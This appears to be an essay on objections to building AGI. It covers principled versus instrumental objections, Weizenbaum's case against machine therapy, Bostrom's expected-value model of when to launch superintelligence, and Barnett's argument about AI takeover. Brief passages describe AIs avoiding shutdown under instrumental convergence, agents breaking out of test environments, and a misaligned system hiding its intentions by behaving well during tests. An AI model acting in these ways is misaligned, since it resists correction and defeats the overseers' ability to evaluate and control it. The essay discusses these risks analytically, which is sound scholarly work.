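# Principled and Instrumental Objections to Building Artificial General Intelligence

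## What makes an objection principled or instrumental

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can do, though there is no agreed definition. Superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Several companies are trying to build AGI, and some people think they should not.

Grey and Segerie (2025) note in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI companies claim they will reach AGI within the decade, yet when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, graded companies in summer 2025, none scored above a D for planning against existential catastrophe. Governments, investors and the companies' own staff can still affect whether anyone builds AGI, so it matters which objections are good and what would answer them.

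Those reasons are of two broad kinds. An instrumental objection holds that building AGI is wrong only because harm, such as extinction or suffering, will probably follow. Someone who fears that an AGI would kill everyone objects in this way. A principled objection appeals to a right, a duty, a status, or something valued for its own sake, and does not reduce to expected extinction or suffering. An example is the view that nobody may remake human life without asking the people who live it. Calling an objection "principled" does not mean it is better, and the instrumental objection may well be the better argument.

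Principled and instrumental objections are often expressed in the same terms, and "existential risk" is probably the most confusing of these. Grey and Segerie use it for any threat from which humanity could never recover its full potential, including extinction, permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. A person who worries about disempowerment may expect the machines to treat people badly, which is an instrumental objection, or may object to having any master, however kind, which is a principled one. Philosophers use the term "domination" for being subject to a power that can interfere in one's choices at will, whether or not it does so. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects even to a benevolent superintelligence for roughly this reason.

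An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a far larger scale than any so far. One of Grey and Segerie's examples is trillions of artificial minds doing computational labour under terrible conditions. An objection based on s-risk is instrumental no matter how much suffering is at stake.

How much weight extinction carries also depends on whether the value of an outcome includes the lives of people who may or may not come to exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, here usually those now alive. On an impersonal view, possible future lives count too, so the loss from extinction includes every generation that would have followed.

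### Biotechnology and autonomous weapons

The distinction is older than the dispute over AGI, and critics of genetically modified crops argued along the same lines decades ago. Comstock (2001), in *Ethics and Genetically Modified Foods*, gives their terms. An extrinsic objection concerns the potential harms of adopting modified organisms, while an intrinsic objection alleges that the process of making them is objectionable in itself. Burgess and Walsh, in *Is Genetic Engineering Wrong, Per Se?*, also sort the critics into two main groups, one of which worries about harm to animals, people and the environment.

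Comstock argues that extrinsic objections cannot by themselves justify even a moratorium, because the harms may turn out small or the benefits larger, and nobody can find out without doing the research and field tests. A sound intrinsic objection, in his view, would justify a permanent ban, no matter what benefits the world had to go without.

Comstock, who once opposed agricultural biotechnology himself, goes on to reject the intrinsic objections, largely by asking whether the objector would apply the same principle elsewhere. For example, if people may not take historically unprecedented powers for themselves, then the move from hunting and gathering to farming was wrong. Selling ordinary wheat and pigs would also be wrong if nobody may turn life into a commodity. The charge of playing God depends on which God one has in mind, and Comstock, an evangelical Christian, thinks his own may endorse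 genetic improvement.

That consistency check is useful, and any principled objection to AGI should have to face it. But the fact that people have always sold pigs does not make it acceptable, and an objector can respond to the comparison by condemning both practices. Comstock anticipates this reply and mentions religious traditions that never accepted the buying and selling of life.

The practical consequences he draws apply less well to AGI. Field tests make sense when the experimenters can survive a failure, but Grey and Segerie point out that humanity cannot learn from an existential catastrophe. An opponent of AGI therefore disputes that uncertainty about the harms justifies running the test. An instrumental objection could thus support a moratorium, even a very long one if the risk never came down.

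A second pair of terms comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. A contingent objection depends on facts that could change, such as the risk that today's machines will mistake farmers for soldiers. An in-principle objection, such as the view that no machine should decide to kill a person, would apply even if the machine were flawless.

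An objection that depends on contingent facts can fail when those facts change. For example, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that international law bans chemical and biological weapons largely because they kill indiscriminately, whereas engineers design robot weapons to kill precisely. He expects the robots to become more precise than human soldiers, which would leave anyone who objected only to their imprecision without a case. Hibbard adds that letting machines decide to kill people is a dangerous precedent. This objection is also about consequences, though it sounds principled, because a precedent is dangerous for what it leads to. He rates imprecision below the danger that military AI could let a small group rule by force without needing the cooperation of citizen soldiers, which is again a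 concern about consequences.

An objection can rest on principle and still depend on facts that people can change, so a contingent objection is not necessarily instrumental. Suppose someone objects to a weapon because nobody answers for the deaths it causes. This objection appeals to a duty of accountability and does not depend on the number of deaths, but it lapses once a law makes a commander answerable for them.

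### Two tests in place of one line

A single distinction between principled and instrumental objections therefore conflates two questions: whether an objection depends on a bad outcome or the risk of one, and whether anyone could overcome it by offering enough in return.

The first question, the best-case test, asks whether an objection remains if AGI kills no one, adds no suffering and leaves people better off. The test must also assume that everyone knows beforehand that things will go well, because a gamble can wrong people even when it doesn't harm them. If a stranger plays Russian roulette with a sleeping man's head and the chamber is empty, the stranger has still wronged him. An AGI that happened to prove harmless after its makers had gambled on it would be a similar case. "Better off" here covers only health, safety, wealth and how people's lives feel to them. If it covered everything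 anyone could care about, the test would rule out losses that some objectors care about most.

The trade-off test is whether a large enough benefit could make building AGI right even if the feared thing were still present.

| | A large enough benefit would outweigh it | No benefit would outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
| **Disappears in the best case** | *Expected extinction.* A tiny chance of it might be worth taking for an end to most disease. | *Exposure to risk without consent.* Nobody may gamble with other people's lives, whatever the winnings. Without a gamble there is nothing to object to. |
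| **Remains in the best case** | *Loss of something valued for its own sake.* People thrive, but they no longer make the discoveries, and some think the world poorer for it. | *Making a mind to be a servant.* The mind is content and everyone gains, yet its makers designed it to serve. |

Only the objection from expected extinction is instrumental. The other three are principled, but they differ in what would answer them. A proof of safety would satisfy someone who objects to unconsented risk, but not someone who objects to servant minds. A promise of enormous benefits might persuade someone who regrets a loss, but someone who objects to unconsented risk would see it as a bribe to gamble with other people's lives.

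The classification of some objections also depends on what the objector means. Grey and Segerie describe "ikigai risks", named after a Japanese word for a purpose in life, in which people are safe and materially comfortable but drift because AI does every meaningful thing better than they can. If the worry is that drifting makes people miserable, the objection is about suffering and the best-case test removes it. The objection remains if the worry is that people would lose something worth having even if they felt fine. Surveys that record only a fear of "losing purpose" don't show which of these worries a respondent has.

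### Rules, values and permission

Most entries in the right-hand column rest on a constraint, a moral rule against a kind of act that holds even when breaking it would produce better results. Comstock gives a standard illustration in which six patients need organs and one healthy person has all the organs they need. A rule of always improving the welfare of the most people would require doctors to kill the healthy person. Nearly everyone finds that conclusion unacceptable, and a constraint against killing the innocent would explain why.

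A constraint can be absolute or have a threshold. Suppose that killing one person would save *N* others. Someone who only counts lives will approve if *N* is greater than one. An absolutist will refuse for every value of *N*. Many people are somewhere in between, and refuse when *N* is six but waver or give in when it is a million. Their rule has a threshold, but it is still a constraint because a better result is not enough by itself to override it.

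The entries in the right-hand column describe the absolute versions. A threshold version moves to the left-hand column once the benefit is big enough. Someone who would forbid a company to gamble with everyone's life for profit might allow the same gamble if it were the only way to deflect an asteroid. Thresholds matter for AGI because its promoters promise very large benefits. Anyone who defends a constraint with a threshold has to say at least roughly where the threshold lies, or promoters can always claim to have passed it.

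Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake, not for what it leads to. If the last few hundred speakers of a language all learned another and lived well, some people would still think the world had lost something when the old language died out. Hardly any of them would say that no benefit could justify the loss. Calling something valuable for its own sake doesn't settle how valuable it is, and a reason based on final value, unlike a constraint, can be outweighed. An objection to remaking human nature, a subject of the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, could take either form. It could appeal to a final value to be weighed against other considerations, or to a constraint that forbids certain changes outright.

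A principled objection can be sound and still cease to apply when circumstances change, although Comstock holds that a sound intrinsic objection justifies a permanent ban. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient without asking wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds. If the patient agrees beforehand, the objection ends because the patient's consent removes the reason for it, not because some benefit outweighs it. An objection to exposing people to the risks of AGI without their consent would end in the same way if they gave it. Whose consent would count, and how billions of people could give or refuse it, are hard questions about how to meet that condition. But if someone could meet it, the objection does not justify a permanent ban.

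The surgeon's case also shows that consent can matter even when there is no risk. Someone might object to having a vast change imposed on her even if she knew it would be good for her. This objection belongs in the lower row of the grid because knowing that all will go well does not answer it, although her consent would.

### Weizenbaum's limit and Hibbard's reply

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made one of the earliest principled objections to AI after helping to build it. In 1966 he released ELIZA, a program that simulated conversation. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, often by turning the user's remark into a question. Weizenbaum regarded it as a gimmick. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* retells the story that his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk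 to it in private. Some of his colleagues looked forward to cheap automated therapy for everyone.

Weizenbaum responded in 1976 with a book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes its central claim that, however intelligent machines become, "there are some acts of thought that ought to be attempted only by humans." Weizenbaum ruled out every project that would substitute a computer for a human function involving interpersonal respect, understanding and love.

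Readers took this as a claim about the limits of computers, and some still do. John McCarthy, the Stanford AI researcher, reviewed the book and listed among its main points that computers cannot reason as powerfully as humans. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied having said this. He had written that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain, though he expected that intelligence to remain alien to some human affairs because a computer's experience of the world must differ from a person's. He agreed with McCarthy that one of the book's main points was that there are tasks computers should not be programmed to do.

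Machine psychotherapy was the test case. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with it if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what harm it did to the patient and the surgeon. He argued, roughly, that nobody should lead a patient, or even encourage him, to regard himself as a mere object, and that therapy by computer necessarily has that effect. He concluded that nobody should offer it, whatever it does for the symptoms.

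The objection passes the best-case test, at least on its main reading, because Weizenbaum's complaint does not depend on patients staying ill. The result of the trade-off test is less clear. He states a constraint when he says that some functions ought simply not to go to computers, but his claim that machine therapy would spread an image of the human being "prohibitively costly to human culture" describes a harm that a large enough benefit could in theory outweigh. He also declines to assume the best case, as McCarthy had asked him to, saying that he cannot see how such a system could cure anyone in a reasonably full sense of the word.

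The second step is the weakest because it is a psychological claim that Weizenbaum offers as a fear, without evidence from patients. The figures that Front Porch Republic reports do not settle it. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, more than half of American teenagers said they regularly used AI companions, and 31 per cent of those users found it at least as satisfying as talking to people. The article also cites a finding that 90 per cent of companion users call their companions human-like. These results suggest that people see the machines as similar to themselves, but neither they nor a preference for machine therapy can show whether people also come to see themselves as mere machines, as Weizenbaum feared.

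It is also hard to say which tasks belong to humans alone. Angus (1979), in *Wisdom and Machines*, admired Weizenbaum's book but wondered what concept of judgement could replace the calculation it attacked, and without such a concept the line is difficult to draw. Angus also quotes the passage in which Weizenbaum says that the limits on computers are a matter of what ought to be done and cannot be settled by asking what computers can do. Weizenbaum concludes there that, since nobody now has a way of making computers wise, people ought not now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. The word "now", used twice, makes this conclusion contingent, because it would no longer hold if a computer were wise. The New Republic quoted the same sentence, so the version of Weizenbaum's argument in circulation may be weaker than the one he defended against McCarthy.

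A society could build an AGI and still not let it act as a counsellor or judge, so an objection to those uses is not necessarily an objection to building it. According to RAND's *A Computer and Its Man*, a review of Weizenbaum's book, he meant to show that certain kinds of research ought not to be done, as well as that computers ought not to engage in certain activities. His ban covers projects that propose to substitute computers for people in such roles. An AGI would by definition be able to do nearly all intellectual work, so the ban applies to a developer who builds one to replace people in all of it, including counsellors and judges. It does not apply to a developer who builds one to do chemistry, unless having the capability inevitably leads to using it in those roles. Weizenbaum would find that hard to argue, because he insists that "can" does not imply "ought".

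Hibbard takes the argument from human dignity to be that computers will always lack human judgement and so should not make certain choices about humans. He replies that human dignity requires people to strive to remove their ignorance of the nature of existence, and that AI is necessary for that striving. Human brains evolved to understand their immediate surroundings, and he thinks they may be unable to imagine the ultimate explanation of the universe without help.

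Hibbard's reply to Weizenbaum fails because it attributes to him the premise that machines will always lack some ability, which the stronger form of his claim doesn't need. The two positions also conflict less than Hibbard supposes, since a physicist could use AI to study the origin of the universe while hospitals kept human therapists. Hibbard's positive case has a gap as well. If the explanation of the universe's origin is beyond human imagination, a machine could find it without making any human less ignorant. Hibbard would fill this gap by radically increasing human intelligence, but many people who appeal to dignity would object to that too.

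Hibbard is more convincing when he argues that opponents of AI are not the only ones who can appeal to dignity. He concedes that if humanity gave up AI, people might, with great effort and luck, continue their personal quests for meaning as they have for centuries, but he does not aspire to that future. Someone who treats dignity as a final value has to weigh the understanding Hibbard hopes for against the respect Weizenbaum wanted to protect, and could reasonably favor either. But if respect between persons is a constraint, one can accept everything Hibbard says about the universe and still refuse to hand a patient over to a machine.

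## Extinction risk as an expected-value argument

Some people think that even a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone would be reason enough not to build AGI. The objection from extinction is an argument about expected value, the average value of a choice's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Judging it requires four estimates: the probability of a catastrophe, the loss if one happens, the gain from AGI if none does, and what people would lose by waiting for AGI.

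The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made this calculation twice, with different assumptions about whose lives count. His first version strongly favours caution, and his second often favours speed.

### If future generations count

In 2003 Bostrom estimated how much humanity loses by being slow to settle other star systems. The Virgo Supercluster, which contains our galaxy, has roughly ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, more than ten trillion possible lives are lost with every second of delay. On those numbers, hardly anything seems to matter as much as speeding up technology.

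Bostrom concluded instead that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the value that extinction would destroy. Suppose that the future would last *T* years, each equally valuable. Raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point gains a hundredth of its value, and a delay of *D* years loses *D*/*T* of its value. The two are equal when *D* is *T*/100, which is ten million years if *T* is a billion. Bostrom similarly held that one percentage point of risk reduction is worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same calculation, a fifty-year pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by one in twenty million.

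The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living, that their value can be added together, and that distant lives count for about as much as near ones. At a steady discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a life a thousand years from now has about a ten-trillionth of the weight of a life today, and a one-year delay reduces the future's value by 3 per cent.

The figure of ten million years also depends on waiting being safe. If other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, carry a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, and superintelligence would remove them, then ten years of delay would cancel a one-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk. The acceptable delay would then be ten years rather than ten million. A permanent ban would be even worse if humanity needs superintelligence to reach the stars, because it would prevent the future it was meant to protect.

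The expected-value calculation also doesn't require the future lives to be human, so an opponent of AGI has to explain why a galaxy full of flourishing machines would be a loss. Matthew Barnett argues that the usual answers rest on a hidden bias towards our own species.

### If only people now alive count

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the calculation for people who already exist. Around 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares the decision to build AGI with that of a heart patient who must choose whether to risk surgery and will die within months if nothing changes. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because anyone who declines to play is safe.

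In the simplest version of his model there are two options, launching superintelligence today or never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. With it, Bostrom assumes that everyone would have the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 per cent, and at that rate people would live for about 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

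(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* must be less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If superintelligence brought only 20 extra years, so that people could expect 60 in place of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

The general formula allows for differences in the quality of life as well as its length. Let *m₀* be the yearly risk of death before AGI and *m₁* the risk after a successful launch, and let *q₀* and *q₁* measure how good a year of life is before and after. Launching at once beats never launching when

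*x* < 1 − (*q₀m₁*)/(*q₁m₀*)

When the yearly risk of death is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, so a life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to an *m₀* of 2.5 per cent. If quality of life stays the same after AGI, the formula again gives a limit of 97 per cent. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the limit rises to 98.6 per cent if life after AGI is twice as good. In the version with only 20 extra years, the same improvement doubles the limit to 66.7 per cent.

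These limits are high because the model assumes that people would live very long lives if the launch succeeded, and they apply only to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom told readers who discussed the paper online that he never meant 97 per cent as an acceptable level of risk. The figure means only that, under the model's assumptions, launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below that level.

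### How long to wait

A patient might put off an operation in the hope of finding a better surgeon, and people might put off AGI while researchers make it safer. Bostrom assumes that safety work lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting a little longer then has two benefits: people live through the extra time, and the launch becomes less dangerous. Against this, some people die before the launch who would have lived to benefit from it. The gains and the cost balance when the risk has fallen to

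(*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*)

where *r* is the rate at which the risk declines. If safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the formula gives about 19 per cent. Someone who starts with a risk of 50 per cent should wait 9.4 years for it to fall that far, and someone who starts at 10 per cent should launch immediately.

Faster progress on safety makes it worth waiting for a much lower risk, but the wait is short because the risk falls so quickly. If safety work halves the risk every year, it is best to launch when the risk reaches about 3 per cent. With progress of only 1 per cent a year, it is best to launch at about 69 per cent, since waiting longer would lose more years of life than it saved. Waits are longest when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible. The table shows some of the results, first with every future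 year counting equally and then with a discount of 3 per cent a year.

| Risk if launched today | Yearly fall in risk | Best course, no discount | Best course, 3% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 50% | None | Launch at once | Never launch |
| 50% | 1% | Launch at once | Wait 29.1 years |
| 50% | 10% | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 11.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 3.9 years |
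| 99% | None | Never launch | Never launch |
| 99% | 1% | Wait 35.5 years | Wait 97.0 years |
| 99% | 10% | Wait 15.9 years | Wait 17.8 years |

Discounting matters most when safety work is slow. With no safety progress, a 3 per cent discount rate lowers the greatest risk worth taking from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. The higher figure depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. Discounting can also favour launching sooner, because an impatient person does not want to wait for a better life. If life after AGI is twice as good, then even with the discount and no safety progress, launching at once is again the best course at a 50 per cent risk.

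Most people are also more cautious about their lives than a simple average would suggest. Bostrom remarks that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. He therefore values each extra year a little less than the one before, at a rate typical of health economics studies. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, and life after AGI is twice as good, this adjustment lengthens the best wait from 6.7 years to 8.4. Even with this caution, people would still launch at a risk of about 21 per cent.

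A more elaborate version separates the time needed to develop AGI from any deliberate pause before deploying it. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it and use it in their work. In his scenarios the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, then at 25 per cent for a year, and more slowly after that. If AGI is five years away, today's risk is 50 per cent and safety work removes 5 per cent of it a year until then, the best pause lasts about 1.3 years. If people could also speed up development, they should get to AGI immediately and still pause for 1.3 years, which would bring the launch forward by 3.7 years. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

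He gives reasons to expect that burst of progress, but no measurements. The model also puts all the risk of an AI catastrophe at launch, so a system that researchers are still testing cannot cause one. Anyone who thinks an AGI might escape from its testers or deceive them has little reason to hurry to build one just because a pause would follow.

### What the model leaves out

Bostrom does not claim that the model settles what anyone should do. He leaves the analysis of future generations for later work, though he says in a note at the top of the forum version that he may never do it. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, which include theology, the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He treats the launch date as something somebody could choose, although nobody has that control.

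In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of using such disclaimers to set up a "motte-and-bailey", a tactic in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that the world should build superintelligence soon, and the modest one is that this follows if only existing people count. Haggstrom also blames Bostrom for publishing the half of the analysis that counts only existing people first, since humanity may not survive until the other half appears.

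A reader on the forum made the same charge. Bostrom answered that he would not endorse the restriction to existing people all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but the presentation is harder to defend. The abstract opens with the surgery comparison, stated without qualification, before any mention of whose interests count. The working paper also calls it "clear" that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while the forum version calls this "plausible".

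Even existing people want things the model does not count. A comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists happy lives for their children, the world not ending, and a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes and pointed to his discussion of concern for others. Grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people might want to hurry for their parents' sake, and he thinks the two could roughly cancel out. That may be right for concern about living relatives, but the wish for humanity to continue counts only in favour of safety.

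Another reader reran the model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk of extinction at launch starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, then on Bostrom's formula, without discounting, these people could postpone the launch from about 9 years away to almost 20. The delay would reduce the risk from about 19 per cent to about 6, and they would still expect to live for more than 800 years.

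An average also doesn't show how years of life are distributed. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the probability of doom could represent the expected share of people who die at launch. A reader worked out that, under this interpretation, killing 97 per cent of humanity for certain and giving the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each yields an average of 42, more than the 40 years that people have now. Almost everyone would find this monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone, because the survivors could have descendants.

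Bostrom replied that the simple model leaves out distribution, and that some people care about unequal outcomes even if everyone had the same chance beforehand. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the results are the same. The second reply may well be correct, but it appeals to something outside the calculation. If how people die can matter as well as how many die, an opponent of AGI can also say that a company has no right to expose people to the risk. Haggstrom similarly points out that Bostrom never mentions consent, and he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first.

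Bostrom also argues that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. The argument holds only if these people would receive the treatments. He acknowledges that the country that leads in AGI might benefit more than others, but leaves the question out of the paper.

The assumption that people would live another 40 years without AGI is also weak, because medicine might extend life by other means. If it raised life expectancy to 700 years, the limit in the simplest model would fall from 97 per cent to 50 per cent. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI. One reader objected that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although the case for hurrying depends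 on it. In the discussion, Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but said that technical progress had been slow so far.

### The case for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to stop all development of superintelligence. Bostrom describes the proposal in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) as a global ban on advanced AI, its supporting computing infrastructure and research into better AI algorithms. The treaty they propose would have no end date. They think disaster would almost certainly follow if anyone built superintelligence, so they see little chance of getting the benefits Bostrom hopes for.

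Such pessimism rests partly on the theory of instrumental convergence, which Yudkowsky and Bostrom both helped to develop. It holds that AI systems with very different goals would share certain intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. A superintelligence could therefore be dangerous without hating people. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has replied that people who do not build AI systems every day underestimate how often clean-sounding stories turn out to be wrong. Haggstrom accepts that there are many complications, but argues that Amodei should explain specifically why the theory would fail in ways that are good for humanity. If AI systems often surprise the people who build them, that is a reason to doubt any confident forecast, including a reassuring one.

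If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the probability of extinction, much of their disagreement with Bostrom disappears. At a risk of 99 per cent, even his calculation that counts only existing people rules out an immediate launch, unless life after AGI would be about three times as good as life now. The best course would be to wait about 16 years if safety work removed 10 per cent of the risk each year, and to wait for ever if it removed none. A ban without an end date makes sense for someone who expects almost no progress on safety, or who counts future generations and does not want to set a date until the risk is very low.

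An indefinite ban need not be permanent. Bostrom cautiously reads Yudkowsky and Soares as favouring building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. He reports that they suggest, in supplementary material to their book, creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world through the transition. Someone who thought it wrong in itself to create a superior mind would not want experts to help create one. If Bostrom has understood them correctly, their objection is therefore instrumental and would end once people could build superintelligence safely.

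The expected value of a ban also depends on how governments would enforce it and how others would respond. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could backfire. Developers might move to less cooperative countries or into secret military programmes. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. Strict global enforcement would prevent some of this, but it could lead towards a totalitarian system, and a temporary ban could become permanent. Bostrom finds it more attractive for the leading developer to use its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, although he says any such lead is now only a few months.

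All these dangers are plausible, but Bostrom gives no probabilities for them, so he does not show that a ban would do more harm than good. He also grants that a failed campaign for a pause might still bring more money for safety research. A supporter of a ban can reply that even a totalitarian government would be a smaller loss than extinction, especially if people might one day overthrow it.

### Evidence about the risk

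People learn about the probability of catastrophe partly from how AI systems behave, so Bostrom's model lets developers run tests while they wait to launch. The developers start by giving equal weight to seven possible levels of risk, which range from 1 to 99 per cent and average 50 per cent. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk. If developers ran a test before doing any safety work, a failure would raise the average to about 80 per cent and a pass would lower it to about 20 per cent. In the model, developers do best to launch early if the system keeps passing and to continue safety work if it keeps failing.

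When AI agents break out of a test environment, or attack computers they were told to leave alone, the incident is something like a failed test. It is a reason to raise estimates of the risk, but it is less informative than a failure in the model, because future systems may work differently and because developers may learn from the incident how to prevent the next one, which would speed up safety work. Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. Haggstrom cites growing evidence, some of it from Anthropic's own research, that current systems are beginning to show situational awareness, and he warns that a misaligned superintelligence might use it to hide its intentions. A dangerous system that recognised a test could behave well until the test was over, so its developers would learn little from a pass.

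Such incidents change the argument's inputs but not its form. Two people might both raise their risk estimates to 50 per cent after the same incident and still disagree about whether to launch. At that risk, Bostrom's results for existing people range from launching at once to never launching, depending on how fast safety improves and how much the distant future counts. Concern for later generations could add decades to the wait, unless other dangers made waiting just as risky.

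The same argument can therefore support a ban, a pause or rapid development. Someone who thinks the risk is 5 per cent and cares only about people now alive has reason to want superintelligence as soon as possible. Someone who reasons the same way but puts the risk at 99 per cent, and sees no prospect of reducing it, has reason to want a permanent ban. An opponent whose only objection is the risk of extinction has to be willing to support building superintelligence if the estimates change enough.

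## Why it might matter that humans are not replaced

When Bostrom counts future generations, he treats extinction as the loss of the entire future, so a tiny reduction in risk can justify a very long delay. An asteroid that sterilised the Earth would cause that loss, but the AI researcher Matthew Barnett doubts that an AI takeover would, because the AI would still exist afterwards.

### Barnett's argument

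Barnett argues against what he regards as the standard argument for delaying AGI among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. That argument starts from Bostrom's calculation for future generations, then adds that AI could cause an existential catastrophe and that delay would give researchers time to make one less likely. People who argue this way usually think they are reasoning as utilitarians, for whom only total well-being counts, whoever enjoys it.

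Barnett disputes that an AI takeover would mean the loss of all future value. AIs that killed or disempowered humanity could still spread through the galaxies and fill them with complex lives. If those lives went as well as human ones would have, an impartial utilitarian would have no reason to mind who lived them. Anyone who still thinks a takeover uniquely terrible must care about something else, which Barnett thinks is the human species as a category. This is usually called speciesism, a word Richard Ryder coined in the 1970s and Peter Singer popularised. According to *Science and Speciesism*, Singer defined it as a bias in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of others.

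Barnett compares a takeover with the ordinary succession of generations. Everyone now alive will die, people who do not yet exist will run the world, and nobody calls that an existential catastrophe. He also compares devotion to the species with a nationalism that puts the nation's survival above the welfare of its people. He thinks the deaths of living people would be a disaster, but that utilitarianism gives no reason to treat the end of the species as a further, vastly greater loss.

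### What a takeover would cost

Let *p* be the probability of a takeover and *v* the value of an AI-run future relative to the human future it would displace. The expected loss, as a share of the value of the human future, is

*p*(1 − *v*)

Suppose *p* is 10 per cent. If an AI-run future would be worthless, *v* is 0 and the expected loss is 10 per cent of everything humanity could have had. If it would be nine-tenths as good as humanity's own future, *v* is 0.9 and the expected loss is only 1 per cent. If it would be better, *v* is above 1 and a takeover is a gain.

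A tenfold reduction makes little difference to Bostrom's conclusion. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years when *v* is 0, and a million years when *v* is 0.9. A ten-year delay would still be worthwhile unless *v* exceeded 0.999999. Barnett's point matters much more if waiting is dangerous. If other hazards carry a 0.1 per cent chance each year of ending civilisation, and AGI would remove them, the longest delay worth accepting for that one-point reduction falls from ten years to one when *v* rises from 0 to 0.9.

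Nobody knows what *v* is, so the calculation has to use an average. Barnett considers the uncertainty symmetrical, since an AI civilisation could turn out far better than a human one or far worse. If *v* is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the average is 1 and the expected loss is zero. But if it is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average is 0.5 and half the loss remains. To put the average at 1, one needs some reason to think that the good surprises would be as large and as likely as the bad ones, and not knowing *v* doesn't provide one.

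Now suppose that someone also values humanity's own continuation, apart from how much well-being the future contains. Call this value *h*, measure it on the same scale, and assume that a takeover would destroy it. The expected loss becomes

*p*(1 − *v* + *h*)

The table shows what happens when *p* is 10 per cent and *h* is half the value of the human future.

| Value of an AI-run future (*v*) | Expected loss without *h* | Expected loss with *h* = 0.5 |
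|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 6% |
| 1 | None | 5% |
| 1.2 | A gain of 2% | 3% |
| 2 | A gain of 10% | A gain of 5% |

When *v* is 0.9, five-sixths of the loss comes from *h*. A takeover now counts as a gain only if *v* is above 1 + *h*, so *h* is how much better an AI-run future would have to be before the person who chose that number would accept a takeover. Someone who thinks replacement is forbidden however good the AI-run future would be can't express that view by choosing a number.

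Barnett suspects that most people's *h* is small. He imagines a choice between a hundred years of utopia for everyone alive, after which they die painlessly and sentient aliens settle the Earth, and two hellish years, after which they die in pain and new humans take their place. He expects most people to choose the utopia. They probably would, but this shows only that they wouldn't give up a century of happiness for the sake of the species. A fairer test would be to offer people the same hundred years in both cases and ask whether they cared who came next.

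### Whether an AI civilisation would be worth having

An opponent of Barnett can argue that *v* is low instead of relying on *h*. On any view that counts only felt experience, a galaxy full of AI systems that felt nothing would be worth no more than a galaxy of rock. Yudkowsky and Soares raise this possibility in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book. Barnett replies that many effective altruists hold theories on which the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever hardware runs them, so they can't just assume that AIs would lack it. Doubt about the moral status of AIs lowers *v* without bringing it to 0. If there is an even chance that the AIs would be conscious, and *v* would be 0.9 if they were and 0 if they weren't, the average is 0.45 and the expected loss is 5.5 per cent.

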